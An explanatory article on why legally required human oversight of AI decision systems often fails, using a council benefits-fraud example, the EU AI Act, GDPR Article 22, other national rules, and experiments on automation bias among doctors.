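# Why human oversight required by AI policy often fails in practice

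## What is human oversight, and what does it need in order to work?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person watches an AI system at work and steps in when it goes wrong. Governments and companies rely on it where a mistake could deprive someone of a job, a correct diagnosis or a welfare payment. Its best-known legal version is Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The practice is older than modern AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the operator had to prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where a person had to authorise consequential actions, and to machine learning, where people's responses helped to train the model.

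A town council might use software that compares benefit claimants' declared income with tax and bank records and flags the claims it scores as likely fraud. An officer opens each flagged file and clicks "confirm" or "reject", and the council stops a payment only after a "confirm". If the software flags a seasonal worker because it counted a single payment of back wages as monthly income, the officer is supposed to catch the mistake before the worker loses the money for rent. But the officer may have forty files to clear before lunch and a screen that shows the fraud score without the payslips, and nobody may have explained what would justify a "reject".

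Formal oversight is what a law, policy or job description assigns, and in this office it is complete because a person decides every case. Operational oversight is what overseers, the people whose job is to monitor the system and intervene when needed, can and do notice, decide and change in daily work. The council has very little of that. *Humans in the Loop*, from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), says such an officer is supposed to keep a council's system from counting as fully automated and to catch its errors. Filling the post may be enough for the first, but catching errors requires operational oversight, and *Humans in the Loop* expresses doubt that the arrangement reliably catches them.

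Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where a reviewer is present but lacks the time, evidence, authority or incentives to judge independently. Office records may not show this. If the officer confirms 97 of every 100 flags, the software may be excellent, or the officer may have stopped reading them. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that a high rate of unchanged approvals is compatible with both explanations.

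### What an overseer does

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition of human oversight that grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. A cashier who happens to spot the seasonal worker's problem is not providing oversight in this sense, because the council had not given the cashier the role or trained anyone for it. Under this definition, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. The council would therefore have to show that fewer people wrongly lose their money, rather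 than just count the files it reviewed.

Monitoring means continuously observing a system's behaviour and outputs against some benchmark, such as an error rate or a legal standard. Gaube and colleagues treat it as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers cues until the evidence is strong enough to warrant action. Monitoring can fail because a cue is unavailable, overlooked or misread. The seasonal worker's payslip may be in a database that the officer cannot open, or on page nine of a scanned file, where the officer will probably miss it. An officer who finds the payslip may still misread the back wages as a regular salary, as the software did.

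Intervention is whatever the overseer does once monitoring reveals a risk, such as correcting an output, referring a case to someone else, halting a process, or having the system retrained. An override is a narrower kind of intervention, in which the overseer rejects or changes a system's output, as with the "reject" button in the benefits office. An override protects only one claimant, so if the software misreads back wages every time, somebody has to repair it or switch it off. The officer, who sees one file at a time, may not notice the pattern. Gaube and colleagues therefore spread oversight over several layers of an organisation.

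"Oversight" has no settled definition. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "control" for operational measures that act before or during a system's use, and "oversight" mainly for governance and for review after the fact. Most of the literature uses "oversight" more loosely and includes real-time overrides. The distinction is still useful because oversight that is meant to prevent harm needs some form of control. An officer who sees that the flag is wrong can't prevent harm without a way to block it.

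How much should the council expect of the officer? Gaube and colleagues describe three goals, each more demanding than the one before:

- **Handover.** The human takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The software might find that two income records conflict and pass the file to the officer without a score.
- **Error detection.** The human identifies inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it. The software has produced a confident flag against the seasonal worker, and the officer must discover that it is wrong.
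- **Synergy.** The human overrides the bad outputs and leaves the good ones alone, up to the point where human and system together do better than either would separately.

Systems have to be designed to hand cases over to a person. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes the belief that systems will pass unusual cases to a person as a flawed assumption. Without a mechanism for deferring, a system can register high uncertainty and still proceed.

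A hypothetical example shows why synergy is much harder to achieve than error detection. Suppose software flags 100 files, 80 of them correctly and 20 wrongly. An officer who rejects 15 of the wrong flags and 5 of the right ones leaves 10 mistakes, half as many as the software would have made alone. A more suspicious officer rejects the same 15 wrong flags but also 25 right ones, leaving 30 mistakes, compared with the software's 20. Both officers caught the same errors, but the second made the office's decisions worse. To achieve synergy, the first officer would also have to make fewer mistakes than a colleague who read all 100 files without the software.

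### In, on and over the loop

Writers on oversight classify arrangements by where the human stands in relation to the "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in data and produces a decision. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) find this spatial picture unhelpful and propose a causal test, which is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the system produces no decision, because the person's contribution is a necessary step. With a human on the loop, the decision goes ahead by default, but the person can prevent or change it. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

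The benefits officer is in the loop because payments continue until somebody clicks "confirm". If the council set the software to suspend a payment after 48 hours unless the officer objects, the officer would be on the loop. The change would matter most when the officer is ill or overwhelmed, because claimants whose files were neglected would have their rent money cut off instead of continuing to receive it.

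*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a human over the loop as working at a greater distance, setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance. In the council, the head of benefits would have this role, choosing the score above which the software raises a flag and reading a quarterly report on errors. The Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), calls a similar role "human in command" and includes the power to suspend the system. The labels are not standard. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, treats "human-over-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop" as the same arrangement, so a policy that uses either term needs to specify what the person can do.

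*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a weakness in each position. Approval in the loop gives the strongest control, but it is the slowest and turns into rubber-stamping when there are many cases. Supervision on the loop is more efficient but depends on sustained vigilance. Review over the loop can handle large volumes, but reviewers notice harm to individuals late. The work recommends combining the three according to the stakes, with individual approval kept for decisions above a certain value or decisions that affect vulnerable people.

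Oversight in the sense that the law intends requires someone who is prepared and able to correct the process. Baum and Laux distinguish this from the in-the-loop position, in which nothing happens without the human. The officer's click is a necessary cause of every stopped payment, but it would be even if the officer clicked "confirm" without looking. One person can be both in the loop and responsible for oversight, as the benefits officer is, but Baum and Laux regard the combination as a design problem that the organisation has to solve. Manheim and Homewood argue that employing someone to approve a predetermined result provides only a "veneer of human oversight" over an essentially automated process.

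### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and derive four conditions that an overseer must meet to be effective. If the officer reviewing the seasonal worker's case fails to meet any one of them, the worker loses the payment.

The first is causal power, the ability to change the outcome. Suppose the payment system acts as soon as a flag appears, and a "reject" only adds a note to the file. The officer can see the error and object to it, but cannot change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues call such a choice a "pseudo-option", and their examples include a stop button that does not work and a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default.

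Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation. The officer needs to know something about the claimant and about how the software goes wrong, and what each available action will lead to. An officer who has only a score can do little more than guess, but perfect knowledge is unnecessary. In the seasonal worker's case, it might be enough to see the payslip and know that the software handles irregular income badly.

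Sterz and colleagues use "self-control" to mean that overseers can decide on a course of action and follow through with it. Illness or lack of sleep can take this ability away, and so can work so dull that a normal person's mind is bound to wander. In that case, oversight fails even if the overseer is conscientious. An officer at the end of a long run of near-identical files may have the payslip open and the power to reject the flag, but still click "confirm" out of exhaustion.

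The last condition is fitting intentions, which means the officer must want to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to the other interests involved. Malice can prevent this, but divided duties are probably a more common cause. If the council also expects the officer to recover as much money as possible, every "reject" counts against that goal. Paperwork can have a similar effect. Sterz and colleagues note that requiring people to justify their decisions may make them more careful, but may also lead them to let a known error stand if each override means filing a report.

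On this account, a person must also meet the first three conditions to be morally responsible for an outcome. So if the "reject" button does nothing, the officer is not morally responsible for the stopped payment, even if the officer's name is on the form. Gaube and colleagues describe the same mismatch as an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility for preventing harm but not the means to do it.

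The four conditions come from conceptual analysis, and Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that it will often take empirical research to establish which features of a job help or hinder each one. Effectiveness is also a matter of degree, and they leave open how much of it a given setting requires. A council could use the list to find the weak point in its arrangements, but not to predict how many wrong flags the officer will catch.

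### Automation bias

A system's good record can threaten these conditions by encouraging automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. The classic definition, which Sterz and colleagues quote, describes people using an automated aid "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

It leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error occurs when someone follows a wrong output. For example, the officer confirms the flag against the seasonal worker because the software raised it, although the payslip in the file contradicts it. An omission error occurs when someone fails to act because the system gave no alert. Suppose the software normally warns the officer when a tax record is out of date. This time no warning appears, so the officer assumes the record is current, although its date is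 on the screen, and decides the case using a two-year-old salary.

Automation bias occurs when a person accepts a system's output instead of checking it. An officer who reads the payslip, thinks it through and confirms a flag has done the job, even if the flag later proves wrong. The bias isn't simply laziness, because, as Sterz and colleagues observe, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks when a system is nearly always right. If nothing bad follows for a while, the habit can become what psychologists call "learned carelessness". The officer loses epistemic access first, by no longer looking at the payslips, and may then lose self-control or fitting intentions.

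### From noticing to being heard

In practice, the seasonal worker's protection depends on five steps. The officer must notice the problem, judge it correctly, have the authority to act, know when to act, and be heard. If each step succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five would succeed only about 59% of the time.

Noticing means seeing that the income figure looks odd for someone in seasonal work. Judging means working out that the figure is back wages and that the flag is therefore wrong. Authority means that the officer may reject the flag and that the rejection takes effect.

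To know when to act, overseers need an intervention threshold, which is a stated condition under which they must override, pause or stop a system. For instance, the council might require overseers to override any flag based on a single payment. Many organisations set no such threshold. The EDPS describes operators who are unsure whether their employer expects or even permits them to challenge an output.

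The officer needs to be heard because the seasonal worker is probably not the only claimant affected. The officer can reject this flag, but the software will misread other claimants' back wages in the same way until the fault is reported to someone who has the power to repair or suspend it and a duty to respond. An escalation path is the route by which a concern reaches that person, and without one the officer's warning stays in the closed case file.

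## What do laws and policies require of the human overseer?

Most laws and policies on human oversight require a person to take part in a decision, but far fewer specify what that person must be able to do. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) covers 41 documents that mandate or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty-three are laws or bills, and eight are official guidance. The other ten concern American risk-scoring tools that courts use to predict whether a defendant will be rearrested or that Allegheny County uses to screen reports of child neglect.

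Twenty of the 41 policies, all of them laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by software. Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa forbid such decisions by default, while Brazil, Bahrain and Uganda allow them but protect the people affected. Twelve of the twenty include a right to have a human review the decision afterwards. Read literally, most of these restrictions would not apply to a council that has an officer click "confirm" before it stops a benefit payment, because its software never decides alone.

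Another 14 documents stress human discretion, meaning the person must be free to disagree with the software. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, a tool that predicts rearrest, advised staff to "use their professional judgment and override the computed risk as appropriate". In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the use of COMPAS in sentencing on the understanding that judges would exercise discretion over each score. Discretion allows the benefits officer to reject a flag, but it doesn't help the officer work out which flags to reject.

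Only seven documents call for "meaningful" human input, which their drafters added because a person can be present and still contribute nothing. A working party of European data protection authorities wrote that oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and the UK's data protection regulator warned that a decision is still automated if a person merely rubber-stamps it. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green finds three recurring elements in them: the reviewer has the competence and authority to disagree, understands how the system works, and weighs all the relevant information instead of relying on the output.

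These elements overlap with the conditions that Sterz and colleagues derived, since authority gives the overseer causal power and understanding is part of epistemic access. But none of the elements covers their condition of self-control, which an overseer can lose through fatigue.

The survey counts each document equally, whether it is a vendor's manual or a regulation that covers the whole EU. It also predates the final AI Act, so it includes the Act only as a 2021 proposal. Still, it shows which kinds of oversight drafters usually chose, and Green uses it to argue that governments should stop treating human oversight as a remedy for flawed algorithms.

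### Article 22 and the nominal reviewer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is the model for many of the "solely" laws. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

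If the council let its software stop payments automatically, Article 22 would apply, and the council would need one of the exceptions and the safeguards that come with it. If an officer has to click "confirm" first, the council can claim that the decision is no longer solely automated. The claimant then loses the protection of Article 22, though the officer perhaps spends only a few seconds on the case. Green points out that any nominal human involvement is enough under the letter of such laws, which gives organisations an incentive to add superficial reviewers to bypass the rules.

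Courts have made this harder. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score, and the applicant wanted SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

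The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the lender, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but would not have to explain it under the rules on automated decisions. The Court therefore considered how much the software's output determined the result, rather than who formally made the decision.

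The Court gave no figure for "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all consumer loan applications, so the ruling does not settle what happens when staff depart from the score more often. The ruling is probably bad news for a benefits office where the officer confirms 97 out of 100 flags, because that rate may be evidence of heavy reliance even if the officer reads carefully.

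Eight months earlier, in April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had considered the role of human reviewers in a case about Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. Uber said that its software only produced signals, that a specialist team investigated them, and that two members of the team had to agree before an account was closed. A lower court had accepted this as human involvement, but the appeal court did not, because Uber had not shown that the employees' role was much more than symbolic. For example, Uber had not explained what qualifications and knowledge they had.

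In a parallel judgment, the same court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to disclose information about the "fraud probability scores" and earnings profiles it used in automated decisions about drivers. Drivers brought these cases largely to find out how the companies had made decisions about them.

After these rulings, an organisation that claims Article 22 does not apply because a human reviews its decisions needs evidence of what the reviewer contributes. Two signatures are not enough if nobody can say what the signatories knew. But the rulings only identify insufficient involvement. They don't specify how long a reviewer should spend on a file or when a reviewer has to reject one.

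### What the AI Act asks of providers and deployers

Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends on whether a human took part in the decision. The AI Act goes further and requires that the human be able to oversee the system effectively. It divides the work between the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. In the benefits office, the software company is the provider and the council is the deployer.

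The oversight duties cover only "high-risk" systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law. The rest have uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, policing and essential public services. Software that helps decide whether someone keeps a welfare payment would very likely be covered.

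According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems with suitable interface tools so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and in foreseeable misuse. Providers may build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

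The provider must supply the system in a form that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
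- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

The first of these could matter most for the seasonal worker. The software company would have to tell the council that its product handles irregular income badly, if it knows, and give the officer a way to notice when this happens. A screen that showed the officer a fraud score but no payslip would be hard to defend. The duty on automation bias is much weaker because it concerns only awareness, and an officer who knows that people tend to trust software may still confirm the wrong flag. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure whether overseers catch errors, although the EDPS has since published a checklist of practical measures.

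Article 14 obliges the provider to make it technically possible to stop the system, but it does not give any particular employee stop authority, the recognised right to do so. A junior officer may have a stop button on the screen and good reason to believe that pressing it would lead to a disciplinary meeting.

Article 14 is most specific about remote biometric identification, which includes facial recognition at a distance. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum uses where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

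Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The central one is to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The council therefore could not choose an overseer just because that person was available. But the article lets the council organise its own staff and does not say what counts as necessary. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that in practice companies point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough. A chart can show that an overseer exists, which is formal oversight, but not that the overseer has time to open the payslip.

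Several other duties in Article 26 support the overseer's work. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and ensure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. They must keep the system's automatic logs that are under their control for at least six months. They must also tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes or helps make a decision about them. The seasonal worker would at least learn that software was involved, and an investigator could later check the logs.

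Article 26(5) comes closest to setting a threshold for intervention. If a deployer has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. Deployers must also report serious incidents, under separate deadlines.

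Both belong to the organisation, however. The council has reason to consider that the software is dangerous only once somebody with influence in the council knows what the officer knows, and Article 26 sets no procedure for getting the information to that person. The officer must be able to reject the flag against the seasonal worker, but the article never requires the officer to override that or any other individual output.

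A separate duty in Article 27 may fill part of this gap. Certain deployers, including public bodies, must assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must describe how they will carry out human oversight and what they will do if a risk materialises, including their internal governance and complaint arrangements. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, a notice from November 2026, opened a consultation on the form that deployers will have to fill in. The final wording of its questions will partly determine whether deployers describe a real escalation path or only give general assurances.

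### The rules do not apply yet

As of December 2026, the duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to take effect for Annex III systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became applicable on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The duties are now due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

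Older systems may have longer to comply. The Act generally applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the cut-off date only if their design changes significantly after it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A council that bought its fraud-detection software years ago might therefore use it until then without meeting the Act's requirements, though the GDPR would still apply.

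One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Companies that follow the EU's harmonised standards are legally presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. The European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. Providers still have no harmonised standard defining effective oversight.

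The Omnibus also weakened a broader training duty. Providers and deployers originally had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI had sufficient AI literacy. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that they now have to support the development of AI literacy, without guaranteeing any specific level for any individual. Article 26 still requires that overseers of high-risk systems have the necessary competence and training, so in practice they could end up better trained than other staff who use AI at work, who are covered only by the general duty.

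### Adding a person does not make a system low-risk

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a company cannot avoid these duties by placing a human between its software and the final decision, though it might avoid those of Article 22 that way. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, as the provider describes it in instructions, sales material and technical documents. A reviewer does not change that purpose, so human involvement "has no effect on the classification". Human oversight is a requirement for systems already classified as high-risk.

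The Commission published a draft of these guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. They still appear to be unfinished. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, and the amended Act gives it until the beginning of August 2027. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) covered the Commission's other AI Act consultations on 24 November and did not announce a final version, though this is only weak evidence that there isn't one. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

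The human's role still matters in one provision, Article 6(3), which lets a provider exempt an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision (European Commission, *Article 6*). The system must meet at least one of four conditions, each of which depends on how the work is split between the software and the person.

One condition is that the system performs only a narrow procedural task. Software that sorts school applications by grade level could qualify because it leaves the judging to people, but software that ranks the applications or labels documents "useful" and "less useful" could not. Another condition covers preparatory tasks. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that shows a benefits official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines. If the tool recommends an outcome or evaluates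 the specific case, it is no longer preparatory, even if the official makes the final decision.

The other two conditions apply when a person has already finished the work. A system may improve the result of a completed human activity, such as by flagging contradictions in a finished report, but it may not arrive at a substantially different answer. Or it may check completed decisions for inconsistencies with past patterns, such as a teacher's grading pattern, but it must not replace or influence the earlier assessment without "proper human review". The draft defines a proper review as a meaningful and comprehensive one in which the reviewer considers both the system's result and the material behind the original assessment. The system should flag each discrepancy and supply information about it. This guidance is more concrete than anything Green found in the seven "meaningful" policies, but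 it applies to a small part of the Act.

So a human can help a provider qualify for an exemption by doing the substantive work before or after the system runs, but not by approving the system's own evaluation. The council's fraud software would not qualify because it produces a score for each claimant. It would probably also fail because a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their economic situation or reliability, is always high-risk if it falls under Annex III. A provider can't avoid this by splitting such a system into harmless-looking modules, since the draft treats components that jointly influence a decision as a single system.

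The weak point is that providers assess their own systems. They must document their reasoning and register the system, and authorities can request the documentation. But the assessment happens before the system goes on the market and concerns its intended use. A tool sold as a neutral summary of case files may, after six busy months, become the only thing officers read. Its summaries would then determine the outcome of cases in practice, even though its formal role was still preparatory.

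### Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, bases the required human involvement on a system's likely impact, which departments rate from level I to level IV. Systems at levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement, but at levels III and IV a human must make the final decision. The directive also requires training for employees to review, explain and oversee the system. It makes a senior official, normally an assistant deputy minister, responsible for compliance. The public can hold that official to account, but someone else will review the individual cases.

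The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with more permissive rules, which allow significant automated decisions in most cases. Organisations must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

The British Act improves on the word "solely" by counting a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Adding a purely nominal reviewer should therefore no longer be enough to take a decision out of that category. When judging whether involvement is meaningful, organisations must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Green found in 2022 that "meaningful" had no precise definition, and the Act does not otherwise define it, although ministers can make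 regulations about which kinds of involvement qualify.

In the United States, the main federal text is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them, train the people who operate them, and ensure suitable human oversight, intervention and accountability. When practicable, they must also make sure the system has a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. People affected should have access to timely human review and an appeal where appropriate. Agencies must stop using a system that does not meet the minimum practices, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

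All three governments give the claimant a more definite way to challenge an error than they give the overseer. If software wrongly stopped the seasonal worker's payment, the worker could complain or appeal. An employee who noticed the same fault affecting hundreds of others would have to rely on whatever procedure the department had.

### What the texts specify

The table compares the provisions on four points that matter in daily work. "Review time" is the time an overseer must have for each case. "Escalation path" is a way for the overseer to raise a warning, not an appeal by the person affected.

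| Text | Named role | Review time | Intervention threshold | Escalation path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | No | No | No; the affected person can contest some decisions |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Partly: competent, trained people with authority and support, but no specified post | No | Partly: the deployer must suspend a system that may present a risk; no rule for single outputs | Partly: from the deployer to the provider and authorities; none from the overseer to management |
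| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Partly: a senior official answers for compliance; an unspecified human decides at levels III and IV | No | No condition for rejecting an output | No; the affected person has recourse |
| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | No | No | No | No; the affected person can obtain human intervention and contest the decision |
| US, memorandum M-25-21 | Partly: a chief AI officer in each agency, but no specified reviewer | No; appeals should receive "timely" review | Partly: agencies must stop using non-compliant systems unless they have a waiver; no rule for single outputs | No; the affected person can appeal where appropriate |

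## Can people spot an AI system's mistakes?

The AI Act calls for overseers to detect anomalies and override wrong outputs. Researchers have studied how well doctors, bankers, recruiters and the staff of a child-welfare hotline do this. People catch some errors, but they miss many they had the information to catch, and they reject a good deal of correct advice. Their success seems to depend largely on whether they have information the system lacks.

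### Noticing that a system has started to fail

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with an AI that got worse as people used it. Forty-eight participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from the AI. The paper calls them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents working under supervision, and only 11 were experienced doctors.

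The researchers told everyone that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation, but they had edited its recommendations by hand to control how often it was wrong. It was correct on 90% of the first ten recordings, then on 60%, 50% and 0% of the next three blocks of ten. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something had broken.

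Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half, 24 people, had to give their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the recommendation. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people commit to their own judgment before or while using the AI's answer. It also let the researchers measure how well those participants did unaided.

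Participants using the AI classified 81% of the recordings correctly in the first block and 58% in the last. In the two middle blocks, they were more accurate than the AI, which scored 60% and 50%, but less accurate than the unaided baseline. Unaided accuracy did not change significantly across the four blocks, so harder recordings can't explain the decline. Participants gave up some of their right answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones.

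The last block shows this most clearly. There were only two possible answers and the AI's was always wrong, so participants were right exactly when they overrode it. Their accuracy was 58%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing, so they followed the AI's wrong answer about four times in ten.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest two tests of successful oversight: whether the human and the AI together do better than the AI alone, and whether they do at least as well as the human alone. In the first block, participants failed to beat the AI, which was right 90% of the time. In the other three blocks they beat the AI but did worse than they would have unaided. Whether oversight worked in those blocks depends on what a hospital would otherwise do. Participants prevented many errors compared with running the AI unsupervised, but their diagnoses were worse than if doctors had worked without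 the AI.

Cognitive forcing did not help overall, with the two groups doing about equally well. In the last block, the people who had answered first did worse, with 52% correct against 65%. Schlicker and colleagues had expected them to do better. People who answered first became less confident in their unaided answers as the experiment went on, although those answers were no less accurate, and their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. The researchers tentatively suggest that these people may have done worse because they treated each disagreement with a supposedly excellent system as evidence that they were wrong.

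Few participants realised that the AI was deteriorating. Six of the 48 mentioned it unprompted, and 18 reported it when asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, although every recommendation was wrong by the end. Missing the decline affects more than the individual diagnoses, because someone who overrides a few odd recommendations without seeing a pattern has no reason to report the system.

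The experiment was small and artificial. Participants had no patient in front of them and almost no medical history to work from, and a real system's accuracy would rarely fall from 90% to zero within 40 cases. Everyone completed the blocks in the same order, which may have influenced the results. The mismatched pictures also make it impossible to tell how much of the last block's result came from the AI's errors alone. On the other hand, participants didn't face the fatigue and time pressure of a hospital ward, which would probably have made the task harder.

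### Wrong advice and the evidence against it

An earlier experiment showed that wrong suggestions can strongly influence specialists. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

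Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The experiment shows that bad advice can mislead radiologists, but not how often it does so at work, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

On other tasks, experience may better protect people from an AI's mistakes. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a study in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan normal in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers called it normal in 19 of 30 readings with or without the AI.

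An AI can also cause omission errors, in which people miss something because the AI failed to mark it. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers found a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they worked with the AI.

Some of this difficulty may not be specific to AI. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. Training in AI also doesn't seem to be enough to prevent such errors. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six written cases. Those who received deliberately flawed suggestions from a language model in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received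 unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the course reduced the harm.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether seeing how each decision turned out helps people spot an AI's mistakes. Its two experiments involved 223 people who said they were practising physicians. Each participant treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. Participants chose whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The classification was worthless, because patients with either label recovered at the same rates.

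In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Participants gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the correct rating was 50 for both groups. The average rating was 70 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the rest. In a real clinic, a wrong label like this would keep a useful drug from many patients who needed it.

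In the second experiment the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Participants still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the correct rating was zero for both.

This may happen because people who follow the AI's label most of the time see few cases that could prove it wrong. A participant who treats 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients will see about 16 of them recover, which looks like success. To discover that the drug is useless, the participant has to compare that recovery rate with the rate among the seven untreated patients, about five of whom also recover.

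Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the participants may have had good reason to defer to the AI. The participants knew nothing about the disease, the instructions did not say whether anyone had validated the AI, and doctors learn in their training to follow established classifications. This is a reasonable defence of their treatment decisions, but a weaker one of their ratings of the drug, which they could have based on the recoveries they had just watched.

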